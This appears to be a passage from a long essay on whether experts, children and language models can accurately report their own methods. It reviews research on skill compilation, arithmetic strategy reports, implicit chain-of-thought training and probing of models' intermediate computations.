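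The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 such conversations with both replies and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. For comparison, they used a three-step framework from an earlier cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors. In that framework, the tutor infers the type of error, determines a strategy and identifies the intention behind it.

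GPT-4o used each of the two sets of steps to write replies to 122 new mistakes. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics each read one set and wrote replies too. GPT-4o then scored all the replies out of ten. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.25 points higher with the model's steps than with the experts' framework, and the novices' replies scored about 0.52 points higher.

Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. But they measured how good the replies seemed and did not check whether the steps described how the teachers had decided. They scored the machine-written replies by averaging ratings for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the novices' replies by averaging ratings for the first two. In both tests, the model's steps significantly improved caring but not usefulness. One step is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's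 effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who read it opened with a phrase such as "Great job". Most teachers could probably have told the researchers that they encourage children.

The format of the advice may matter as well. The experts' framework lists about ten options each for strategy and intention, and "encourage the student" is only one of them, while the model's eight steps are instructions for a novice. When the researchers made GPT-4o compress its advice into three steps, that advice no longer did significantly better than the experts' framework in either test. General tips on correcting students from two university websites scored about as well overall as the eight steps, although they did worse on usefulness. A version of the model's advice that drew on all 420 available conversations beat the tips overall.

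GPT-4o wrote the steps and many of the replies, and also scored the replies, so the scores could have favoured its own style. The researchers checked for this fairly carefully. A model from another company gave broadly similar scores, and so did a repeat of the first test with two newer Claude models. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated 40 replies, and their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71), though less well on usefulness (0.54). None of these checks tests whether the children would learn more, or explains why GPT-4o's replies scored 0.68 points higher than the expert teachers' own. Steps that only captured what the teachers knew might make the replies more consistent, but if those replies outscore the teachers' own, the scale is probably rewarding something besides expertise.

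A better test would use the model's steps to predict what a particular teacher does next. Researchers could show the teacher new mistakes that differ in one respect, such as whether the pupil guessed or misunderstood the question, and see whether her replies change as the steps imply. They could then ask her to write her own steps for a novice, in the same format and at the same length, and compare how well the two sets predict her replies. If the model's steps predicted them better, they would contain something about her method that she could not state herself.

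## What happens to a taught method with practice?

An expert who cannot state a rule may have lost the ability to state it through practice, or may never have had that ability. A method taught through explicit instructions is easier to study because the learner can state it at the start, and researchers can then track how it changes with practice.

### From instructions to a routine

In *Human Performance* (1967), the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided skill learning into three stages. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do and often talk themselves through it, as a new driver does with "clutch down, then first gear". In the associative stage, they link the steps together and make fewer mistakes. In the autonomous stage, the skill needs little attention, and the driver can change gear while holding a conversation.

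These stages describe what an observer would see but not how a learner moves between them. Anderson (1982) proposed a mechanism in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*. At first, the learner holds the instructions as facts and uses general rules, which would work for any instructions, to look up the next one and carry it out. Hambrick (1998) notes in a summary of the paper that learners at this point make frequent errors, rely on words and have to keep the facts in mind while they use them. Practice then compiles the facts into if-then rules for the particular task through two processes. Proceduralization builds a fact into a rule so the learner no longer has to look it up, and composition combines a series of rules into one.

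Suppose a teacher has told a child to add by counting on from the larger number, and the child has to add 3 and 6. Before any practice, the general rules produce these steps:

1. Look up the first instruction, which is to start from the larger number.
2. Carry it out by starting from 6.
3. Look up the next instruction, which is to count on by the smaller number.
4. Carry it out by counting 7, 8, 9.
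5. Give the last number as the answer.

Proceduralization removes steps 1 and 3. The child now has a rule such as "IF the goal is to add two numbers, THEN start from the larger and count on by the smaller", and no longer consults the teacher's sentence. Composition then merges the remaining steps into one rule. Once that rule includes the facts that 7 follows 6, 8 follows 7 and 9 follows 8, it becomes "IF the goal is to add 3 and 6, THEN answer 9", which applies only to this sum.

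Many psychologists think people can report what they have in mind but not the rules that put it there. If so, the child can at first report both the instruction and the counting. After proceduralization, the instruction no longer comes to mind, but the child can still report "seven, eight, nine". After composition, the child no longer thinks of 7 and 8, and can report only the question and the answer. A child who then says "I counted on from six" is describing the method they were taught rather than what they just did.

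On Anderson's account, a learner who practices builds a new rule, and the original instruction stays in the declarative system. The learner may later forget the instruction through disuse, or may go on reciting it for years without using it. *The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) instead describes expertise as often moving knowledge from the declarative system to the procedural one.

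### Stored answers instead of a faster method

Gordon Logan's 1988 instance theory explains how people speed up without any change in the taught method. Each time someone solves a problem, they store the problem and its answer in memory as a separate instance. The next time the problem comes up, the taught method and the retrieval of every stored instance start at once, and the person uses whichever answer comes first.

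For example, suppose counting always takes 2.5 seconds. A stored answer takes half a second plus a random wait, which averages 2 seconds and follows an exponential distribution, so short waits are common and long ones rare. With *n* stored answers, the average response time in seconds is

*T*(*n*) = 0.5 + (2/*n*)(1 − *e*⁻ⁿ)

and counting still wins on a fraction *e*⁻ⁿ of trials.

| Stored answers | Average time (seconds) | Trials on which counting wins |
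|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.76 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.36 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 8 | 0.75 | under 0.1% |

The average response time falls because more stored answers are being retrieved at once, so one is more likely to come back quickly, even though no single answer gets any faster. The first four stored answers cut the average by about 1.5 seconds, and the next four by only about a quarter of a second.

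Real practice curves have this shape too, with large gains early and small ones later. Psychologists often describe them with a power law, *T* = *a* + *bN*⁻ᶜ, where *N* is the number of practice trials. Anderson and Logan both derived roughly this curve from their theories, so finding it in data doesn't favor either theory. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort showed that a power law can appear just because researchers average the results of people who learn at different rates.

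Transfer to new problems is more informative, because if practice speeds up a general method, it should help with problems the learner has never seen, whereas stored answers should help only with old ones. Logan used alphabet arithmetic, in which A + 2 = C because C comes two letters after A. At first, people take longer the further they have to count. After much practice, the distance hardly matters, but it matters again as soon as they get new letters, which favours stored answers. But the amnesic patients who practised mirror reading also became faster on words they had not seen before, which stored answers can't explain.

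A failure to transfer does not refute Anderson, though, since a rule that turns 3 and 6 into 9 is also useless for other sums. In a cleaner test, Rabinowitz and Goldberg (1995) had one group practise the same 12 alphabet arithmetic problems many times and another practise 72 problems a few times each. The 72-problem group did better on new additions, as they would if their counting had become faster. The 12-problem group did better when the researchers turned the problems into subtractions, such as C − 2 = A, as they would if they had stored the answers as facts. A stored fact can be used in either direction, but an if-then rule for addition works only one way. Practice can evidently both speed up counting and store facts, and how often the same problems recur affects which effect dominates.

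The two theories have different implications for a child who says "I counted." If the child has compiled the method, no counting took place. If the answer came from a race, the child may have begun to count but retrieved a stored answer before finishing. The report would then describe something the child did, but the counting would not explain the answer. Psychologists still dispute which of these happens when adults do small sums.

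### Drifting away from the method

Learners also change a taught method in ways that neither theory would predict from the instructions alone. In 1977, Guy Groen and Lauren Resnick taught preschool children to add with blocks. The children counted out the first number, counted out the second, and then counted the whole pile, so 2 + 6 took 16 counts. After weeks of practice, about half of them, without being taught to, started from the larger number and counted on, which takes only two counts for the same sum.

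Groen and Resnick inferred the children's methods from their response times. A child who counts everything should take as long over 2 + 6 as over 4 + 4, because the totals are the same. A child who counts on from the larger number should be much quicker at 2 + 6. The group was small, and average times can hide switching between methods. But the change from counting everything to counting on from the larger number is hard to explain as compilation, because merging the taught steps would not make a child who hears "two" first start from six. The child also has to use the fact that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

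In 1996, Stephen Blessing and John Anderson studied how adults skip steps when solving problems in an invented form of algebra they had never practised. The participants first had to show every line of a solution. When they were later allowed to leave lines out, they soon did. Their timings suggested that they at first worked out the missing lines in their heads and only later stopped doing so. When a line is missing from a written solution, then, the person may have skipped the step or just not written it down.

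People also learn what they can ignore. In research that began in 1996, Hilde Haider and Peter Frensch had participants check strings such as E [4] J K L. This one is correct because four letters of the alphabet are missing between E and J and the rest follow in order. At first, errors appeared only in the part up to J. With practice, people stopped checking the later letters, and they often missed errors when the researchers put some there. Anyone who still claimed to check the whole string would have been misreporting their method. However, Haider and Frensch later argued that people have some voluntary control over what they ignore. If so, they should often be able to report what they are ignoring.

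Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) asked golfers what steps a typical putt involves and what they had done in the putt they had just made. Experienced golfers described a typical putt at greater length than novices but said less about the putt they had just made. Beilock and Carr called this poor recall "expertise-induced amnesia". They also gave some golfers a putter with an odd shape and weight, which did not suit an experienced golfer's routine. The experienced golfers who used it remembered more about their individual putts, so a general habit of saying little does not fully explain their short answers with a normal putter.

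These results are evidence against the idea that practice simply takes away the ability to describe a skill. The experienced golfers could describe putting at greater length than the novices could. What they lacked was a memory of the particular putt, presumably because they had paid little attention to its steps. Their long descriptions may still have been wrong about their own putting, since a golfer can learn a list of steps from a coach, and the length of the list doesn't show whether the golfer follows it. (Whether paying attention to the steps also makes an expert putt worse is a separate question.)

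### Training a model to drop its written steps

Developers can do something similar to a language model by training it to write out its working and then gradually taking the working away. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an early attempt to move written steps inside a model, compares the aim with the way people leap to conclusions once they have thoroughly internalized a concept. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler and more effective method. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written working.)

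The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, which was five years old and tiny by the standards of the time. The model first learned to write out its working before the answer, so for 12 times 34 it wrote 48 + 360 and then 408. They then removed the working from the training examples a little at a time, starting from the left, and kept training until the model gave the answer straight after the question.

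The model eventually got 99% of nine-digit multiplications right without writing any steps, and was about 11 times as fast as a model that wrote them. A model trained only on questions and answers got none of them right, and only 29% of four-digit multiplications. Accuracy on seven-digit problems was lower when the researchers removed the steps twice as fast. The method was less successful on school word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 51% of these after the same training, compared with 68% when it wrote out its steps and 38% when it had trained without them.

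Learners in Blessing and Anderson's experiment skipped steps once they no longer needed them. Here, the researchers removed the steps on a schedule, and the model had to find a way to do the task without them.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why written steps can help a model learn even if they are later removed. They studied parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s among *k* particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. Written steps reduce the difficulty of learning this task from exponential to polynomial in the length of the string. Huang and colleagues prove that a model can keep this advantage while its trainers remove the steps in log₂ *k* stages, so eight relevant digits would take three stages. The proof covers only this task and their training schedule.

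### Do the steps survive inside the model?

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studies a small model that had learned four-digit multiplication by this method. The model got every answer right, while the same network trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right.

To find each digit of a product, a model has to combine products of single digits with the carry from the previous column. In 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Bai and colleagues found that the model's first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at earlier positions in the text, and that its second layer collects the ones needed for each digit of the answer. A probe could also read the column totals, such as the 10 above, much more accurately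 from this model than from the one that had failed to learn.

So the model does have intermediate steps, but they don't seem to be quite the ones in its training text. The text worked in rows, multiplying 12 by 4 and then by 30, while the mechanism that Bai and colleagues describe works in columns. If such a model recited its original training text to explain how it multiplied, the account would be only partly right.

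A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Bai and colleagues found further evidence that the column totals are useful. They trained a network without written steps but also trained it to make the running total readable, and it learned to multiply perfectly.

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, compared a model trained to internalize its steps with one that was just told to skip them. The first was the Mistral 7B that Deng and colleagues had trained, and the second was Qwen2.5-72B, a general model about ten times as large. The problems were chains such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, ending with a question about the last value. Yu probed each model's activity at the end of the question, just before it answered.

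In Mistral, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers, each starting to emerge once the previous one was clear. On five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it could finish, and it got only 4.8% right. In Qwen, Yu could find the first value and the final answer but hardly any of the values in between, yet Qwen answered 65.2% of the five-step problems correctly. Yu speculates that Qwen guessed the answer from experience.

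Another possible explanation is that Qwen worked out D as soon as it read the line about D and stored the value there, much as Bai's model stores its products at earlier positions. A probe at the end of the question might then miss it. Yu's other experiment fits this explanation. When he reversed the order of the lines, so that the only known value came last, no model could work out the values as it read, and Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems fell from 65.2% to 14.9%. Probing at each line would show whether Qwen calculated the values as it read.

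Mistral's score also fell from 78.2% to 13.7% on reversed problems with three steps, and to 10.0% when Yu just divided every number by ten. It had a narrow step-by-step routine, rather like the habits that the amnesic patient E.P. lost when researchers changed the format of his task.

Some newer models generate lists of numbers before they answer, instead of writing out their working in words. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), training for one such model, Coconut, replaces written steps with these lists one at a time, while training for another, CODI, brings the model's internal state closer to that of a model that writes its steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that CODI forms the expected intermediate values on short chains of calculations, but on longer and harder ones it keeps only some of the later values or shows no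 sign of the steps.

Even the positive results need a control. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes a version of Coconut that has the same slots for intermediate work and the same training stages, but can't pass its internal state from one slot to the next. If step-like patterns also appear in that version, they are not evidence that Coconut reasons by passing results between slots.

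### Can training on text compile a procedure?

Chen and Qu (2026), in *InvestPhilBench*, argue that models can't reliably encode procedures from training on text alone. They draw on Anderson's idea that people compile facts into procedures by applying them. Text is a declarative medium, they say, and training on it alone provides no opportunity to apply anything. They inferred this conclusion from Anderson's theory and did not test it by training a model.

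The premise is doubtful, because text also contains procedures being carried out. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model in training usually receives a written record of a procedure's execution rather than its blueprint. A page of worked sums is such a record, and a model learning to predict the next digit on it is also doing something like practice, since it makes an attempt and the training algorithm corrects it. Deng and colleagues trained their multiplication model entirely on text, and it learned to carry out a procedure that it no longer wrote down.

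Chen and Qu could be right about a narrower claim, that a model can't learn a procedure just by reading instructions. Cook, Sapora and colleagues tested this with short computer programs in *Programming by Backprop* (2025). In one experiment, they trained models on the code of 200 functions but included examples of the code being run for only 100 of them. They then tested the models on the other 100 without showing the code again.

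Training on instructions alone did not teach a model to follow them. But once a model had learned from other functions how code relates to behaviour, it could often run a function it had only read. For one model, Qwen3-14B, reading a single piece of code worked about as well as seeing 100 worked examples. The models could run such functions to some extent without writing out the steps, although less reliably than when they had the code in front of them. These results contradict the claim that text can't compile procedures, but support the idea that instructions need to be paired with some practice in execution.

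It is less certain how far such learning extends to new problems. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's solutions to scientific problems, which the stronger model had written with the help of explicit procedures. The smaller model then solved 20% of all the problems without the procedures, compared with 13.75% after training on solutions written without them. On the problems held out from training, the figures were 10% and 6.67%. These percentages match three and two problems out of 30, so the difference could easily be luck.

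InvestPhilBench itself provides little support for Chen and Qu's claim. It tests whether models know the decision procedures of famous investors, each a series of "gates". Warren Buffett's first gate, for instance, rules out any company outside the industries he understands, so a model that goes on to discuss a drug company's share price has already made a mistake. In an early pilot, models scored 16 percentage points lower on questions about a whole procedure than on questions about the meaning of a principle. Four newer models scored slightly higher on the whole-procedure questions.

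Chen and Qu now rely on a stricter score, which gives credit for naming each gate, stating its verdict and citing its conditions. Three of the four models scored about 0.77 out of 1 for reconstructing a procedure and 0.57 to 0.62 for applying one to a new case. But reconstructing a procedure means describing it, so a model that leaves out a condition has failed a test of declarative knowledge. The questions about new cases come closer to testing execution, but there were only 12 of them. The models also had to answer from memory, so a low score could mean they didn't know the procedure. Different AI judges marked different models, and Chen and Qu describe the results as preliminary.

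### Does a rule become routine within a conversation?

Outside training, a model usually gets a procedure as text in its context. AI agents now often come with "skills", which are files of instructions for particular jobs. *Think with Skills* (2026) uses Anderson's distinction to point out that these files remain descriptions in ordinary language for the agent. The agent is like a child who still has to look up the teacher's sentence.

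*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can get beyond this. Each model receives a rule and one to three examples, then 10 to 15 turns of related but misleading conversation, and finally a new problem. Only the first attempt counts. One rule defines a new operation, *a* Ω *b* = 2*a* + *b*², so the correct answer to 3 Ω 4 is 22. Other rules reverse the usual order of a command's inputs or require a fixed greeting.

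Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on these tasks among the 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with 76.67%. Five doctoral students in computer science each scored 100%. The top five models averaged 93.8% on tasks about surface format but only 60% on those that combined several rules. Qin and colleagues conclude that models lack a way to turn experience into automatic behaviour.

The results show that these models often failed to apply a rule after a distraction, which is a serious fault in an assistant. They are much weaker evidence about whether a rule has become routine. The conversations were only about 500 tokens long, so the rule was still in the context, and a model could succeed by consulting it again. Its weights did not change. A few examples would be far too little practice for a person to compile a rule or store many answers. The students probably got full marks because they remembered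 the instruction, which is declarative knowledge.

To find out whether a rule had become routine, researchers would have to give the model extended practice, take away the rule, and check that it could still do the task. They could then change the rule without warning. Someone consulting an instruction can switch as soon as it changes, but a routine tends to persist. Haider and Frensch's participants, for example, kept ignoring the last letters after those letters had begun to matter.

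## Can people report accurately how they did a sum?

Anthropic's researchers could check Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by looking inside the model. Psychologists can't observe a person's method as directly, and for half a century they have relied largely on response times. Different ways of adding take different numbers of steps, so someone who used the method they describe should be quicker on sums that need fewer steps by that method.

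### Timing a method

Suppose a child says that she started from the larger number and counted on. To add 3 and 5, she would start at 5 and count three more numbers: 6, 7, 8. To add 8 and 2, she would start at 8 and count two: 9, 10. If every count takes her equally long, her response time is

*T* = *a* + *b* × min

where min is the smaller of the two numbers, *b* is the time for one count, and *a* is the time for everything else, such as reading the sum and saying the answer. She should be slightly quicker at 8 + 2 than at 3 + 5, even though the total is larger. Other ways of counting predict different patterns.

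| Method | Counts for 3 + 5 | Counts for 8 + 2 | Counts for 2 + 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on from the larger number | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting on from the first number | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Counting from one up to the total | 8 | 10 | 10 |

*Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* (Behrens, Kühn and Jäkel, 2024) estimated *a* and *b* from other researchers' data on 200 children with an average age of 12. It used only the correct answers that the children said they had reached by counting, about a quarter of the total. On average, each count took 0.43 seconds and everything else took 1.72 seconds. At those speeds, 3 + 5 takes about 3.0 seconds and 8 + 2 about 2.6.

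The time a child takes on one answer can't confirm her report, though, because her times vary too much. By Behrens and colleagues' estimates, a typical child's times for 3 + 5 would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds, roughly three times the difference in time between the two sums. She would have to do each sum about 60 times before that difference reached twice its standard error, and by then she would probably remember the answers. Researchers have usually dealt with this by averaging over many children and many sums, but that creates another problem.

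### When averages hid what children did

In 1972, Groen and Parkman proposed that first and second graders (mostly aged six to eight) add small numbers by counting on from the larger one. In both Europe and North America, children's average response times rose with the smaller number, as the theory predicts. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (1988), Robert Siegler explains why he nevertheless concluded that the theory was wrong.

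In a study published the year before, he had timed young children on simple additions and asked how they did each one. The average times fitted the equation again. But the children said they had counted on from the larger number on only 36% of trials. They described five methods in all, and most children described at least three.

Siegler then sorted the times by the method the child reported on each trial, and found that the theory was right only when children said they had counted on from the larger number. On those trials, the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variance in their times, a better fit than for the data as a whole. For every other reported method, it accounted for less than 40%.

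The averages could be misleading because children choose different methods for different sums. They most often remember the answer when both numbers are small, as in 2 + 1, and mainly count from one when both are large, as in 5 + 5. Remembering is quicker than counting from one, so the average time rises as the smaller number goes from 1 to 5, even though the children in these examples didn't count on from the larger number.

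The children probably did remember what they had just done. When they said they had counted, their times followed the smaller number much more closely than on other trials. They wouldn't have produced this pattern by simply saying "I counted" whenever an answer took a long time. Children of this age often count aloud or on their fingers, however, which may make counting easier to remember than a method that leaves nothing to see or hear.

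There is also some evidence that adults' reports distinguish between different processes. *When is working memory important for arithmetic* (Cragg, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Hecht in which adults judged whether small sums were correct while producing random letters. When they reported counting, each task interfered with the other, and people took longer if the number being added was larger. When they reported remembering the answer, their arithmetic still suffered but their letter production did not.

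Adults tend to use counting for harder sums, so some of this difference may come from the difficulty of the sums rather than the method. When Cragg and colleagues told people which method to use, a second task that loaded their memory interfered with every method tested. Interference alone therefore doesn't show that someone was counting.

Brain recordings have a similar limitation. In *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, Brunner, Koren and colleagues (2021) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 children as they subtracted and multiplied. After each answer, the children said whether they had remembered it, worked it out, or didn't know. The patterns for remembered and worked-out answers differed in much the same way as in adults. But the analysis included only small problems whose answers the children said they remembered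 and large ones they said they worked out. The difference could therefore come from the size of the problems (6 − 2 versus 36 − 8, for example) rather than from the methods the children reported.

### Children who misreported a new method

Siegler and a graduate student, Eric Jenkins, then tried to watch children discover how to count on from the larger number. They chose four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the method and gave them seven sums a day for about 30 sessions. They filmed the children and asked them after each sum how they had done it.

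Seven of the nine children discovered the method. Some realized at once that they had found something new and more efficient. Others didn't notice the change, and Siegler reports that some of these children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number, so their reports were clearly wrong. Siegler doesn't say how many children did this or how often.

Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, looked for the same thing in a method that children use silently. They gave German second graders problems of the form *a* + *b* − *b*, such as 14 + 8 − 8. A child can add 8 and take it away again, or can see that the 8s cancel and answer 14. Of the 39 children they tested, 31 did not use the shortcut in the first session, and these 31 continued for another seven weekly sessions.

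Siegler and Stern classified each answer by how long it took, any visible or audible calculation, and what the child said straight afterwards. If a child took at least eight seconds, and both their behaviour and their report indicated adding and subtracting, the researchers counted the answer as a calculation. If a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said they had not calculated, they counted it as the shortcut. Sometimes a child answered within four seconds with no sign of calculating but claimed to have added and subtracted, which Siegler and Stern called an unconscious use of the shortcut.

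Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut without reporting it before they first reported it. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, reports that children averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before their first unreported use and under three seconds on that first use. The four-second limit guarantees part of this drop, because a slower answer would not have counted as an unreported shortcut. The position of the unreported shortcuts in the sequence of trials is better evidence, because lucky guesses would not cluster just before a child first reported the shortcut. Among children who received only *a* + *b* − *b* problems in four of the sessions, unreported shortcuts made up 80% of the three trials just before that first report, compared with 9% of trials in the experiment as a whole.

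The children had the words to describe the shortcut, since 80% of them reported it within five trials of first using it, according to *Unconscious Insights*, Siegler's summary of the experiment for a general psychology journal. But they may have been reluctant to admit to it. A seven-year-old given a sum with three numbers might feel that ignoring two of them is cheating, and become more willing to mention it once nobody objects. Telling some of the children at the start that shortcuts were welcome would test this. If they still claimed at first to have added and subtracted, reluctance would be an unlikely explanation.

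Siegler also describes a computer model of these children, built with Araya, which suggests that their reports may not have been entirely wrong. The model starts each problem by adding from the left. With practice, it detects the matching numbers earlier and stops adding sooner. A child who worked this way might have begun to add 8 to 14 before switching to the shortcut. "I added and subtracted" would then describe what the child had started to do, just as "I counted" might describe a count that the child started before remembering the answer.

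In the model, a method becomes reportable only once the number of uses multiplied by the average time per use passes a threshold. If the threshold is 10, a calculation that takes 12 seconds passes it on the first use, but a shortcut that takes 2.5 seconds passes it only on the fifth. This reproduces the delay before children reported the shortcut, which is unsurprising because Siegler and Araya designed the model to fit these data. The rule also can't fully explain what people can report, because it implies that methods generally become easier to describe with use, whereas people tend to stop reporting the steps of a highly practised method.

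### Reports that change with the question

Adults' reports also depend on what researchers tell them beforehand. In 2001, Kirk and Ashcraft asked adults how they did simple arithmetic. The instructions suggested to some adults that people usually remember the answers, and to others that people use methods such as counting. The adults' reports shifted toward what the instructions suggested.

The instructions might have changed only what people said, in which case some reports were wrong. Or they might have changed how people did the sums, so that the reports were accurate but described behaviour the experiment had caused. Response times can help to show which happened. If people who heard about counting did count more, their times should have depended more on the smaller number. If their times followed the same pattern as everyone else's, probably only their descriptions had changed.

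This makes it hard to say how often adults count. Metcalfe (2010) writes in a doctoral thesis that Canadian university students use a procedure instead of remembering the answer on up to 40% of basic additions. They report using procedures much more often when a sum is written in words ("six + seven") than in digits. These figures come from reports, and *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic* warns against comparing such percentages across studies that gave different instructions. It also notes that having to report a method after every sum affects the speed and accuracy of less fluent people more than that of skilled ones. Asking people how they did a sum may therefore affect the performance of those whose methods vary most.

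Researchers can reduce the bias. Brunner and colleagues gave every child the same scripted explanation, with examples of both remembering an answer and working it out, and made sure the children understood that neither was better. They also let the children answer "I don't know", an option that anyone who has no idea how they got an answer should have.

Researchers can also control the method. In Siegler and Lemaire's choice/no-choice design, people first choose between two or three methods and later have to use a single method for every problem. The later trials show how fast a person is with each method, and researchers can compare those times with times from the trials where the person had a choice. Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018) point out in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* that the design limits people to the methods on offer, which may not include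 the one they would normally use.

Caviola and colleagues also warn that people may over-report methods that stand out and under-report fast ones with few steps. For a child, the method that stands out is often the one taught at school. The Italian third and fifth graders in their study had learned to subtract in columns, so that 45 − 29 becomes 15 − 9 = 6 and 3 − 2 = 1. A child could instead take 30 from 45 and add 1. If she forgot exactly what she had done, she might describe the column method because she knows how to explain it. In one experiment, the children described their methods freely, and in the other they chose from a list. The results were broadly similar, but this doesn't rule out such errors, because children could misremember under both conditions.

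A distracting task can change reports too. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, based on a lecture, describes experiments in which adults judged statements such as 7 + 4 = 12. When they also had to do a second task or repeat sounds aloud, fewer reported counting and more reported remembering the answer. The lecture treats this as a change of method, which is reasonable because it is hard to count in your head while saying something else. But some people may have kept counting and been too distracted to notice. If so, their response times should still have risen with the number of steps they had to count.

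### Do adults remember 3 + 4 or count it?

Most adults say they just know that 3 + 4 is 7. Researchers have generally agreed, reasoning that years of practice link each small sum so strongly to its answer that seeing the sum brings the answer to mind. Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot challenged this in 2013. They argued that adults may add very small numbers by a fast, unconscious form of counting, scanning along a mental number line or through the sequence of number words. If they are right, adults who say they just know the answers to these sums are misreporting how they get them.

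Thevenot and Barrouillet's evidence is that adults take slightly longer as very small sums get larger. Their 2020 paper, *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures*, reviews data they published with Kim Uittenhove in 2016. When one number was 1 and the other was no more than 4, response times rose by 28 milliseconds for each increase of 1 in the other number. Above 4, the rise was only 7 milliseconds. For problems outside the very small range with totals from 7 to 10, the average slope was −5 milliseconds, so larger problems took no longer.

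They attribute the boundary to the limits of attention, which can hold about four items at once. The process they propose must represent each number as a quantity, and a number above 4 is too large to hold in attention as a whole. On this theory, an adult counts to get 3 + 4 but remembers the answer to 3 + 5, without noticing any difference between the two methods.

Siegler's children described counting on from the larger number, which takes a single count for both 2 + 1 and 4 + 1 and so predicts no difference between them. The proposed process can't just be a faster version of this strategy, because it must also take longer as the larger number increases, perhaps because it has to move along the number line to reach that number. At 28 milliseconds a step, it would also be about 15 times as fast as the counting that Behrens and colleagues measured in 12-year-olds.

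In a 2018 review, Yalin Chen and Jamie Campbell defended the view that people recall the answers to simple sums from memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet report that the review's argument relies on Campbell's theory that people are slower on larger sums because related facts interfere with one another during recall. Chen and Campbell also disputed the boundary at 4, saying that when one of the numbers is 1, response times rise in a nearly straight line up to a total of 8. They left out totals of 10, which researchers have long found to be unusually quick for their size, and totals of 9, which might be quicker because they are close to 10.

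Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that times don't rise in a straight line. They rise from 2 + 1 to 4 + 1, drop at 5 + 1, and then go up and down irregularly. Thevenot and Barrouillet also object to the exclusions. In the 2016 data, people were no faster on totals of 10 than on totals of 9. If being close to 10 helped with 9, it should also have helped with 11, but people were much slower on totals of 11. Removing totals of 10 hardly changes the result anyway, since the slope for the other problems with totals from 7 becomes 1 millisecond instead of −5. If interference makes larger sums slower, times should rise across these problems too.

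Chen and Campbell also objected that there is no evidence that digits up to 4 automatically call up a matching set of items in the mind while larger digits do not. Thevenot and Barrouillet answer that they never claimed this. On their account, the series of steps runs automatically once a person intends to solve the sum and has each number in mind as a quantity.

The flat times on medium-sized sums are hard to explain with the interference theory as Thevenot and Barrouillet describe it, but they are not direct evidence of counting. For sums with a 1, the rise depends on just three problems, 2 + 1, 3 + 1 and 4 + 1, and totals about 56 milliseconds. People might recall 2 + 1 slightly faster than 4 + 1 for other reasons, such as having met it more often. Behrens and colleagues note that it is surprisingly hard to tell from response times alone whether a process runs in steps or does several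 things at once. The alphabet arithmetic experiments are also some evidence for memory, since the distance between letters almost stopped mattering after enough practice, although nobody practises alphabet arithmetic for as long as they practise 3 + 4.

*Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, a more recent brain-imaging study, reports that part of the parietal lobe responds more strongly to changes in the size of very small sums as children get older, and interprets this as a sign that counting becomes automatic. It argues that most earlier imaging studies, which seemed to show a shift from calculation to memory, did not examine such small sums, and that the procedures they studied were slow and conscious. But this part of the brain also responds to quantities in general, so a stronger response to 4 + 3 than to 2 + 1 could come from the larger numbers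 themselves, without any counting.

Asking adults more carefully would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect an adult to see 3 + 4 and think of 7 almost at once, without noticing any steps. A better experiment would teach people new sums made of unfamiliar symbols, have them practise small and large sums equally, and track response times for long enough to see whether, among the smallest sums, they still rise with the size of the numbers. If they did, how often people had practised each sum could not explain the rise.

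### What makes a report trustworthy?

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposes that people can report what they were attending to while they did a task. Their reports are most accurate when given during the task or immediately afterwards, before they forget. They are much less accurate when a researcher asks for causes, reasons or general descriptions, because people may never have attended to that information and so have to infer it. Ericsson and Simon use this to explain why people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments gave wrong reasons for their behaviour.

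A child who takes half a second over each count meets these conditions well. To count from 5 to 8, she has to keep her place, so she attends to 6, 7 and 8 in turn, and she still remembers doing so if a researcher asks at once. This is probably why Siegler's reports worked. An adult adding 3 + 4 fails the first condition because nothing comes to their attention between the question and the answer. "It just came to me" may be an accurate report of that. An adult who says "I remembered it" is also saying where the answer came from, which they have to infer from how quickly it arrived.

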